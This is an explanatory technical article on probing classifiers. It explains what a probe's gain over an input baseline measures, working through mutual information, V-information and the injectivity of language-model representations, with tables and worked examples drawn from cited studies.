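# What probe gains over an input baseline measure about learned representations

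## What is a probe gain over an input baseline?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Probing is a method for finding out what information the activations contain. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, stores the activations, and labels each input with some property, such as the part of speech of a word or the emotion in a sentence. The researcher then trains a small separate predictor, called a probe, to recover the label from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which many studies of language models have used.

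A probe may score high only because the property is easy to predict from the input. So researchers often train another probe on the input, or on a simple description of it, and subtract its score from the first probe's. The difference is the probe gain over an input baseline.

### The parts of a probing experiment

Write X for the input and φ(X) for the representation, meaning the activations that the network computes from X at some chosen layer. The same input always gives the same activations, so φ(X) is a deterministic function of X. The target, Y, is the property to predict. The probe comes from a probe family, V, a set of functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Most often the family is linear, and the probe computes

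ŷ = softmax(Wφ(X) + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network alone. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, suggested thinking of probes as thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once.

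Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) describe a fairly typical experiment in *From Encoding to Generation*. They ran 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled "angry". At each layer they averaged the activations over the words of a description, which gave 3,072 numbers per description. They trained linear probes on 80% of the descriptions and held out the other 800, because a probe with thousands of weights per label can come close to memorizing its training examples. They also chose the layer and the penalty on large weights using only the training data, so they used the held-out descriptions just once, for the final score. The chosen probe, at layer 11, classified 63.6% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

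### The subtraction

Let Perf(R) stand for the held-out score of a probe trained on R, whatever R may be, and let B be the input baseline. Then

gain = Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) states the practice in this form. For the emotion study, B can be a count of the words in each description, weighted so that rare words count for more (TF-IDF). A classifier on those counts reached 54.6%. The gain is 63.6 − 54.6 = 9.0 percentage points, or about 509 correct descriptions against 437. With 800 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of a little under two points, so a nine-point gain is well beyond sampling noise. But the margin over guessing was 53.6 points, and word counts alone account for 44.6 of them.

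The 72 extra descriptions are a net figure, since the two probes may be right about different items. A gain can therefore be small or negative even when the representation holds information that the baseline lacks. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a baseline that uses only the word scores well. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes the part of speech only where the word leaves it ambiguous. It would score worse than the baseline, so its gain would be negative. They propose measuring the conditional gain instead, which compares a probe given both the baseline and the representation to a probe given the baseline alone.

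The practice comes from two papers. Alain and Bengio called linear classifiers on hidden layers "probes" and used them to compare the layers of image classifiers with each other and with the raw pixels. Zhang and Bowman (2018), *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, is usually cited for subtracting the baseline. Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which training task teaches a network most about syntax. One of their probes predicted each word's supertag, which is one of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. Giving each word its most frequent supertag was right 71.6% of the time, so they plotted probe accuracy in percentage points above that figure.

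Researchers still compare probes with baselines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports each probe's result as a margin over the strongest of four baselines built from the question text. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) reports every probe score alongside several baselines on the same data.

### What counts as the input

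The phrase "input baseline" covers comparisons that answer different questions, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

B may be the full raw input. Alain and Bengio trained a linear probe on the pixels that enter ResNet-50, an image classifier, and it was wrong on 99% of validation images. A probe after the network's last block was wrong on 31%. The 68-point gain cannot come from information about the image that the pixels lack, since the network received only the pixels. With this baseline, the gain measures how much harder the target is to predict from the raw input than from the representation, for that kind of predictor. The gain shrinks if the predictor on the pixels is stronger, and it would almost disappear if that predictor were ResNet-50 itself.

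B may instead be the embedding layer, the first layer of a language model, which replaces each word or word fragment with a fixed list of numbers regardless of its neighbours. The gain is then meant to show what context and the later layers add to the identity of the words. In the emotion study, a probe on the embedding layer scored 54.5%, one fewer correct description than with word counts. The two baselines may differ more in other studies, because training shapes the embeddings too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that in Pythia-160m, another small language model, the embedding layer alone supports a substantial part of a probe's success at a task meant to detect a "world model" (an R² of about 0.45, a score explained below). Subtracting the embedding layer's score therefore removes some of what the network learned, along with the information in the words themselves.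 Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline avoids this problem because it is computed from the labelled data without using the network.

Finally, B may be a list of surface features chosen by the researcher, such as word counts, text length, or the year a question mentions. This baseline tests one declared shortcut at a time. Kazei probed Qwen3-1.7B for whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends. The probe was right 98.2% of the time, and text features reached 94.0 to 95.2%. Nearly every such question names a year, so the probe's accuracy need not reflect self-knowledge. Kazei treats the remaining three points as a check on the year cue and draws no conclusion from them about the model's internals. On a different target, whether the model is about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly, the gain was 7.4 points, about four times the spread between test folds.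 A gain of this type is relative to the feature list and may fall if someone later adds a feature.

The effect of the choice of baseline is easiest to see when one study applies two baselines to the same labels. Mavani and colleagues probed Toto, a network that forecasts measurements from computer systems, for four labels of each data series. Their baselines were a linear probe on six summary statistics of the most recent stretch of data and the best of several models trained from scratch on the whole input window. They scored the results with macro-F1, an accuracy-like measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

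| Label | Probe on Toto | Six statistics | Best raw-window model | Gain over statistics | Gain over raw-window model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate | 0.766 | 0.409 | 0.633 | +0.357 | +0.133 |
| Type of metric | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.498 | +0.198 | +0.047 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.371 | 0.482 | +0.113 | +0.002 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.471 | 0.635 | 0.961 | −0.164 | −0.490 |

For the domain label (whether a series comes from an application, a database or infrastructure), the probe on Toto's activations has a respectable gain over six statistics but none over a decision-tree model that starts from 15 features of the same window. Both figures are correct, and the first shows that the activations make the domain more available than the six statistics do. Mavani and colleagues point out that the raw-window models are nonlinear and learned from only 500 series, while the probe is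 linear and uses a network that others had already trained on a large corpus. Part of any gap between their scores therefore comes from differences between the predictors.

### Accuracy, R² and bits

Perf can be any score, and the choice of score changes the measured gain. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. For numerical targets the usual score is R², which equals one minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the target. It is 0 for a predictor that always answers with the average and 1 for a perfect one. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a raw R² has no fixed meaning, and supports this with tests on scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. In one dataset the probe reached 0.81, but sequencing depth, a simple technical quantity, already predicted the target at 0.60, so the gain was 0.21. In another the probe reached only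 0.57, but depth alone reached 0.13, so the gain was larger, at 0.44.

The third common score is cross-entropy, the average over the test items of −log₂ of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. An item scores 1 bit if that probability was one half, 2 bits if it was one quarter, and 0 bits if it was one. Lower is better, so the gain in bits is the baseline's cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy of the probe on the representation. For part of speech, Hewitt and colleagues found gains over the embedding layer of 0.20 and 0.16 bits in the two upper layers of ELMo, an older language model.

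Measuring a probe's gain in accuracy can give a very different result from measuring it in bits. Suppose a yes-or-no target has 100 test items, and a baseline probe always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and is right on 90 items, for a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits. Suppose also that three representations each have a probe that is right on 92.

| Probe on the representation | Accuracy gain | Cross-entropy | Gain in bits |
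|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.92 on every answer | +2 points | 0.402 | +0.067 |
| Probability 0.99 on 80 items, all right; 0.6 on 20 items, 12 right | +2 points | 0.206 | +0.263 |
| Probability 0.999 on every answer | +2 points | 0.799 | −0.330 |

The middle probe predicts four fifths of the items correctly with near certainty and is nearly guessing on the rest, which is very different from being slightly better on every item. The last probe is overconfident and loses about ten bits on each of its eight mistakes. Real comparisons show milder versions of this. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with a simple measure of the model's own uncertainty as predictors of which physics problems the model would get wrong under a misleading cue. The probe's probabilities had lower mean squared error, but the simple measure was better calibrated and missed fewer of the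 sensitive cases at the same false alarm rate.

Near its maximum, accuracy no longer ranks representations. Two probes that are both right on 99 of 100 items have the same accuracy, but one that assigns probability 0.99 to its answer each time has a cross-entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that assigns 0.9 has 0.18. The baseline also limits how large a gain can be. Bollepally and colleagues trained probes to distinguish pairs of emotions. For "lonely" against "furious", word counts already scored 92.7%, so no representation could gain more than 7.3 points, and the probe gained 6.1. For "devastated" against "sad", the probe gained 8.7 points out of a possible 33.3. The second gain is larger, although the first probe removed most of the baseline's errors and the second removed about a quarter.

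Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed a probe for morally loaded sentences through the early training of OLMo-2 1B, a language model with public checkpoints. Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps. He also measured how much random noise he could add to the activations before the probe's accuracy collapsed. This measure kept changing, though much of the change disappeared once he corrected for the growing size of the activations. A comparison of three fine-tuned copies of the model gives stronger evidence that representations can differ when probe accuracy is about equal, even well below the ceiling. Peak probe accuracies were 74%, 75% and 75%, but the copy trained on bare moral statements tolerated clearly less noise than the other two.

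### Entropy and mutual information

Bits also connect probe scores to information theory, which has its own account of what one variable reveals about another. The entropy of the target is the uncertainty about Y before anyone has seen the input:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

with the sum running over the possible labels. Ten equally common emotions give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty left over for someone who sees X and draws every conclusion that X allows:

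H(Y|X) = −E[log₂ p(Y|X)]

where E is the average over inputs and labels and p(Y|X) is the true probability of the label given the input. Mutual information is the difference, the amount by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

All of this presupposes an observer with unlimited computation. (V-information is the counterpart for an observer restricted to one probe family.) For such an observer, processing can never help. The data-processing inequality says that any function of the input carries at most as much information about the target as the input does:

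I(φ(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion. Whether the picture contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and the image file already contains that bit. Printing the file as hexadecimal digits preserves the bit, but a person reading the digits could not quickly tell that the picture shows a lion. The inequality becomes an equality whenever φ sends different inputs to different outputs. As Hewitt and colleagues observe, a code that gives each sentence its own arbitrary number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a large language model's activations can have.

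In ResNet-50, probe error falls from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, even though the information about the label can only stay the same or decrease. A positive gain over the full input therefore cannot mean that the network has added information about the target.

### Five claims

Papers lean on probe gains for conclusions of quite different strength, and it helps to have them apart.

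1. *The target is present in the representation.* A held-out score well above chance supports this without any baseline. A gain of zero does not count against it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, warn that even a low probe score is no proof of absence, since the probe may be too weak.

2. *The target is easier to read from the representation than from the baseline.* This is closest to what the subtraction computes. It holds for one probe family, one score and one amount of training data for the probe.

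3. *The network's training made it easier.* The architecture might do part of the work before any learning, so this claim needs a comparison with an untrained network.

4. *The network uses the target to produce its output.* Barez and colleagues list this among the conclusions that probing alone cannot support. Mavani and colleagues tested it directly by blending activations from series that were about to show a burst into those of calm ones. The probe's prediction of a coming burst rose, as it should. Toto's forecasts did not become consistently burstier than when the donor series was random.

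5. *The network spends computation on the target.* A gain is a difference between two scores and contains no count of layers, weights or operations. Alain and Bengio note that training a classifier puts direct pressure only on the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that whatever separability appears earlier is a by-product. A target can thus become easier to read in the middle of a network without the network having devoted any particular effort to it.

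## What would the gain measure if probes were perfect?

The stronger the probe, the more easily it can read a target. To remove this dependence on the probe, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information I(φ(X);Y), which is the same whichever probe is chosen. They concluded that a gain would then describe only the language, not the network.

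### Why the most accurate probe would be the best

The cross-entropy of any probe on φ(X) is the sum of two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|φ(X)) + KL

The first part is the uncertainty an unlimited observer would still have. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that arise because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is at most the mutual information, and the gap shrinks as the probe improves.

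For English parts of speech, H(Y) is 3.61 bits. The best probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about the target. A weaker probe would give a looser bound. On this view, a researcher should always pick the most accurate probe, however complex.

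That went against the common practice of using simple probes, which researchers preferred because a large probe might learn the task by itself, whatever the representation encodes. Pimentel and colleagues replied that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe showing what the representation encodes. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the same equation to argue that the two differ, because a low cross-entropy can come from either high mutual information or a small KL. I think each is right about a different comparison.

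For a single representation, the mutual information is fixed, so a lower cross-entropy always means a smaller error. A gain compares two representations, which can differ in both mutual information and error.

### The gain as a conditional mutual information

To put a probe's result in context, Pimentel and colleagues apply a control function c to the representation. Theirs works in two steps. It recovers from an activation vector the word that the vector belongs to, then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The lookup table may hold fastText vectors, which others had trained on large amounts of text, or one-hot vectors, which merely give each word its own coordinate. The result, c(φ(X)), serves as the input baseline B. The gain is

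G = I(φ(X);Y) − I(c(φ(X));Y) = H(Y|c(φ(X))) − H(Y|φ(X))

The two H(Y) terms cancel. By the data-processing inequality, G cannot be negative, because c only processes what φ(X) already contains.

Pimentel and colleagues then prove that G equals a conditional mutual information, the information that the representation adds for someone who already has the baseline. By definition,

I(φ(X);Y | c(φ(X))) = H(Y|c(φ(X))) − H(Y|φ(X), c(φ(X)))

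c(φ(X)) is a function of φ(X), so knowing it in addition to φ(X) removes no further uncertainty about Y. The last term is therefore H(Y|φ(X)), and the right-hand side is G. This also means that, for perfect probes scored in bits, the gain equals the conditional gain whenever the baseline can be computed from the representation.

### A one-to-one representation loses nothing

Now suppose that φ is one-to-one, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations. Then φ has an inverse, φ⁻¹, which turns activations back into the input. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

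I(X;Y) ≥ I(φ(X);Y) ≥ I(φ⁻¹(φ(X));Y) = I(X;Y)

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and the activations carry exactly as much information about the target as the sentence does. This holds for every target and every one-to-one network, trained or not. Saying that a target is present in the representation therefore means only that the sentence contains information about it.

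The gain of a perfect probe now depends only on the baseline. Over the full input it is zero. Over word identity, W, it is

G = I(X;Y) − I(W;Y) = I(X;Y|W)

or I(T;S|W) in the paper's own letters. This is how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the label once the word is known. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". If one word in ten were ambiguous in this way, with both readings equally common and the context always decisive, G would be 0.1 bits. No property of the network enters the calculation. The same reasoning applies to a declared list of surface features s(X), for which the perfect gain is I(X;Y|s(X)).

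### Parts of speech in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues also estimated the gain in practice. They ran annotated sentences in eleven languages through multilingual BERT and averaged the vectors of each word's fragments. For each language and representation, they trained 50 multi-layer neural probes with different settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and scored it on test data. The targets were part of speech and the dependency label, which is the grammatical relation between a word and the word it attaches to, such as subject or object. To predict dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of both words.

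The table gives cross-entropies in bits for parts of speech, and gains over fastText in bits and as a share of H(Y). Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the rounded cross-entropies.

| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | Part-of-speech gain | Dependency-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | +0.27 (8.8%) | 8.7% |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | +0.16 (4.4%) | 12.2% |
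| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | +0.14 (4.4%) | 6.5% |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | +0.09 (2.8%) | 8.0% |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.02 (0.5%) | 4.1% |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 6.2% |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 8.6% |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 3.1% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 2.2% |
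| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 1.6% |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 1.2% |

The part-of-speech gain is positive in only five languages. The gain for dependency labels, which depend more on context, is positive in every language, though below 5% in five of them. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part of speech is a poor target for studying context, since the word alone nearly determines it. As an evaluation of BERT, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but its negative gains still need to be explained.

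### How a measured gain becomes negative

The true gain over a word-level baseline cannot be below zero. The measured gain is a difference between two cross-entropies, each of which includes its own probe's error. Writing KL(B) for the error of the baseline probe and KL(φ) for that of the probe on the representation,

measured gain = [H(Y|B) + KL(B)] − [H(Y|φ(X)) + KL(φ)]

measured gain = true gain + KL(B) − KL(φ)

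The measured gain is negative whenever the representation probe's error exceeds the sum of the true gain and the baseline probe's error.

For Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues estimate that word identity leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the tag. They base this on counts of how often each word takes each tag, and such estimates run low because many words occur only a few times. If the estimate is right, the true gain is at most 0.08 bits, and the fastText probe's cross-entropy of 0.23 bits includes an error of 0.15 bits. The measured gain is −0.13 bits, so the BERT probe's error would have to be between 0.28 and 0.36 bits. Both errors would then be larger than the true gain.

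Probe errors can also inflate a gain. Replacing fastText with one-hot vectors as the baseline raises the Korean part-of-speech gain from 0.27 to 0.82 bits, although by the same kind of count, context can explain only 0.14 bits. Perfect probes would give the same gain over both baselines if each word has its own fastText vector. But a one-hot probe can only guess the part of speech of a word that wasn't in its training data, and this guessing probably accounts for most of the 0.82 bits.

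The true gain lies between the measured gain minus KL(B) and the measured gain plus KL(φ), but computing either error requires the true probabilities. Switching to another kind of control does not help much. Zhu and Rudzicz show that comparing the real labels with random ones leaves a difference between two KL terms of the same form.

Even a perfect probe can have a negative gain. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words. The word itself can't be recovered from this representation, so the probe could do worse than the baseline. The gain is guaranteed not to be negative only if the representation determines the baseline.

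### Are representations one-to-one?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every contextual word vector is unique. They argued that because sentences are countable and real-valued vectors are not, the probability that two words in context share a vector is zero. This argument is convincing for vectors drawn at random, but a network computes its vectors with operations that can discard information, so different inputs could produce the same vector.

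Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, supplied a proof for decoder-only language models, which process text from left to right. The proof concerns the vector at the last token (a word or word fragment) of a prompt, and goes as follows:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights. The network consists of very smooth operations, so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
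2. A hand-built choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case.
3. Random initial weights from a continuous distribution fall in a set with no volume with probability zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this covers all pairs at once.
4. A step of gradient descent cannot move a positive share of the possible weights into such a set, so training preserves the property.

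They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same final vector. The proof doesn't cover BERT, because its vectors depend on the words on both sides.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the vector at each position in a decoder-only model depends only on the text up to that position, so the proof does not make every vector equivalent to the whole sentence. For example, "love" has the same vector at the start of "love is blind" and of "love your neighbour", so no probe on that vector can tell the noun from the verb. For a probe on a single word's vector, the perfect gain over word identity is I(X≤t;Y|W), where X≤t is the text up to and including that word. This gain is zero for the first word of a text.

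Finite precision is another limit, which Pimentel and colleagues set aside in a footnote. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculate that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each hold 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Possible texts longer than that outnumber the possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector. Most of those texts would be gibberish, though, and the bound does not show whether ordinary prompts ever share one.

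von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, looked for such collisions among prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. There were none at the models' usual 16-bit precision, or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deep layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights leaves the activations free to take many more values. Even a collision costs information about a target only if the colliding inputs differ in their labels, or in the probabilities of those labels. For ordinary prompts and last-token vectors, then, the theorem's equality is a good approximation.

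Pooling, which averages vectors over a text, is less settled. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) treats pooled sentence vectors as not one-to-one, since different sets of vectors can have the same average. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured how often averaging makes differently distributed token vectors look alike, and found modern text encoders robust to this. They tested similarity, so their result does not establish that different texts always have different pooled vectors.

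Image networks give the most reason for doubt. Many use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and so maps many inputs to one output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained linear decoders to reconstruct each layer's input patches from its output. Among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, reconstruction was almost perfect at the first layer of seven of the nine image classifiers (R² near 1.0), but R² was only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last layer. Larger decoders recovered more, so these figures are lower bounds on what survives. If information about the target is lost, a perfect probe's gain over the pixels is negative.

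### Ease of extraction

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. Given the vectors at every position of one layer, it tries candidate tokens for the first position until the model reproduces the observed vector, then moves to the next. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 out of 100 20-token prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The final vector alone also identifies the prompt, but they left an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. A perfect probe would have to do such work however much computation it took, and mutual information does not account for that computation.

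This is the main objection to mutual information as the goal of probing. People who probe a network usually want to know whether it has put information into a form that later layers, or another program, can use easily. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the view that BERT makes syntax easier to extract, and end by urging researchers to formalise "ease of extraction". They note that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because a network with one hidden layer can represent any function if that layer is large enough. They name only one possible existing attempt, the work on V-information.

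Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) soon developed the objection in *Pareto Probing*, which shares authors with the original paper. They agreed that probing is "nonsensical" under the earlier definition, since the most accurate probe describes only the sentence. But they also found that choosing the simplest probes favours one-hot and random vectors over BERT's, because a very simple probe can use little besides word identity. They proposed reporting each probe's accuracy and complexity together.

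Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, attributed the problem to the assumption that the observer already knows the true probabilities. They replaced it with an observer who must learn them from a limited number of labelled examples, and measured how the information available to that observer grows with the number of examples. Processing the input into a representation can help or hurt such an observer. On English dependency labels, vectors from BERT and related models gave negative information when there were very few examples, because the probes overfitted, while fastText vectors gave positive information. On English parts of speech, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the number of examples grew, as the theorem predicts for two codes that both identify the word. The two codes differ in how much data the probe needs to extract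 the same information.

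## What does the gain measure when the probe is limited?

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) takes ease of extraction into account by replacing the unlimited observer of mutual information with one who may use only certain predictors. Under its definitions, a network can increase the information about a target, and a probe's gain over the full input can be positive.

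### V-entropy and V-information

Let R be the variable that the observer sees, such as a representation or a baseline. A predictor f turns a value of R into a probability for each label, and f[R](Y) is the probability it gives to the correct label. If the observer sees nothing, written ∅, the predictor gives one fixed set of probabilities, f[∅]. The predictors that the observer may use form the family V, and the V-entropy of the target given R is

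H_V(Y|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](Y)], over all f in V

where "inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that predictors in the family reach or come arbitrarily close to. H_V(Y) is the same quantity with ∅ in place of R. V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

H_V(Y|R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can achieve. The family limits which functions the observer can apply to R, but not how much data or effort goes into finding the best one.

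If V contains every function, V-information is mutual information. If V instead contains the predictors that output a normal distribution with a variance of one half, centred on a linear function of R, V-information is proportional to R². The negative log-probability of a numerical target is then its squared error plus a constant, so the V-information (in natural-log units) equals the variance of the target times the R² of the best linear fit.

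Xu and colleagues require the family V to satisfy a condition they call optional ignorance. If some predictor in V outputs the probabilities P for some input, V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every input and for ∅. The observer can then always ignore R, so V-information is never negative. A linear probe with softmax meets the condition because setting its weights to zero leaves only the bias terms, which can produce any fixed guess.

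The measured information can be negative when the probe has no constant term. Suppose 90% of the labels are "yes", and R is a coin flip, +1 or −1, unrelated to them. A baseline that sees no input and can predict any probability has an entropy of 0.469 bits. A logistic probe on R with a single weight and no constant does best with a weight of zero, which gives every answer a probability of one half and a loss of 1 bit. The measured information in R would then be 0.469 − 1 = −0.531 bits.

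Adding predictors to a family can only lower the V-entropy. For a family that can make any fixed guess, V-information is at most the mutual information and approaches it as the family grows. This makes it possible to split the error of a trained probe, which the earlier derivation called KL, into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|R) + [H_V(Y|R) − H(Y|R)] + [cross-entropy − H_V(Y|R)]

The middle term measures how much restricting the observer to V worsens prediction. The last term measures how far the trained probe falls short of the best probe in V. Both terms are errors when estimating mutual information, but only the last is an error when estimating V-information, which is meant to include the effect of the restriction.

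### How computation can create information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. Let X be a text encrypted with RSA, a common cipher, let t be the decryption function, and let Y be something about the text, such as its topic. With the public key and unlimited computation, an observer could recover the text, so X and t(X) have the same mutual information with Y. But if V consists of ordinary language-processing functions,

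I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

Decryption has created V-information, whereas under the data-processing inequality, processing X cannot increase mutual information. The inequality holds for an unlimited observer because anyone who has X can compute t(X) and use the result. A limited observer can do this only if, for every predictor f in V, the function that applies t and then f is also in V. Otherwise, t may perform computation that the observer could not.

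A linear probe on the output of a linear layer is still a linear function of the layer's input, so a linear layer cannot raise the linear V-information above that of its input. An invertible linear layer leaves it unchanged. Any positive gain of a linear probe over the full input must therefore come from the network's nonlinear steps.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Some functions, including ones that modern cryptography relies on, are believed to be easy to compute but hard to reverse. If h is such a function and V contains every function computable in a reasonable time, X has far more V-information about h(X) than h(X) has about X.

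Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer's computing time instead of naming a family. They too conclude that deterministic computation can create information for a limited observer. For example, a pseudorandom number generator expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone who has limited time and doesn't know the seed. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure a time-limited observer can learn from data, and they define it through description length. It needs no target, so it bears more directly on the value of a dataset than on whether a layer makes part of speech easier to read.

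### Estimating V-information from a sample

A researcher has only n examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that results. Suppose the log-probabilities of all predictors lie between −L and L. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the V-information computed on the sample differs from the true value by at most

4·Rad + 2L·√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can match random plus and minus signs attached to n examples. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data.

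If L is 5 bits, no predictor gives the correct label a probability below 1/32. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the last term alone is then 0.30 bits, which is larger than many published gains. With a million examples it is 0.03 bits. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. It is useful mainly because it guarantees some limit on the error. Xu and colleagues point out that common estimators of mutual information do badly in high dimensions. One can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and another has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the quantity it estimates.

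The theorem concerns an estimate made by fitting and scoring the predictors on the same sample, whereas a probing study scores its probe on held-out data. The average held-out cross-entropy of a trained probe can't be below H_V(Y|R), which is the lowest average cross-entropy that probes in the family can reach. Apart from sampling noise, an imperfectly trained probe therefore makes the V-information look too small.

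### The gain as a difference

If Perf is the negative of the cross-entropy, a well-trained probe's score on R estimates −H_V(Y|R). Hewitt and colleagues use this to express the probe gain in terms of V-information:

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B) ≈ H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|φ(X))

= [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|φ(X))] − [H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|B)]

= I_V(φ(X)→Y) − I_V(B→Y)

The gain compares how well probes from the same family can predict a target from the representation and from the input baseline. It does not measure what the representation adds to the baseline. If the representation and the baseline each let the probe predict a different half of the target, the gain is zero, even though the representation adds the half that the probe can't predict from the baseline.

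Training error still affects the measured gain, which equals the difference in V-information plus the shortfall of the baseline probe minus the shortfall of the probe on the representation. But a negative gain no longer has to be an error. Pimentel and colleagues measured a gain of −0.13 bits for Turkish parts of speech. This may be correct as a difference in V-information, if fastText vectors make the tags easier to read than BERT's do for the family of neural probes they used.

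This derivation relies on the cross-entropy score. A gain in accuracy is not a difference of V-informations, but a gain in R² multiplied by the variance of the target is.

V-information can also be computed for a single example. For an example with label y, the pointwise V-information is the log-probability of y under the best predictor that uses the input, minus its log-probability under the best predictor that doesn't. The average over the population is I_V, but the value can be negative for an example whose input is misleading. Subtracting the baseline's pointwise value from the representation's would show which examples account for a gain.

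### The family as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. For a linear probe, the hypothesis is that a weighted sum of activations gives the log-odds of each label. Hewitt and Manning had earlier proposed another hypothesis, that distances in a sentence's syntax tree match squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation. Other researchers later tried curved spaces instead.

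The hypothesis is about a probe family paired with a particular target. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a well-known case involving a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes could tell black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other. A linear probe can't, even if the activations also reveal whose turn it is, because the conversion reverses the labels every time the turn changes. The low accuracy for colour therefore shows that the linear hypothesis was wrong for that target, not that the activations lack information about colour.

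Lee and colleagues also list properties that networks encode in other shapes: days of the week on a circle, numbers on a spiral, and, in one recurrent network, the position of a token in concentric layers. Low linear V-information is therefore weak evidence that a network does not encode a property.

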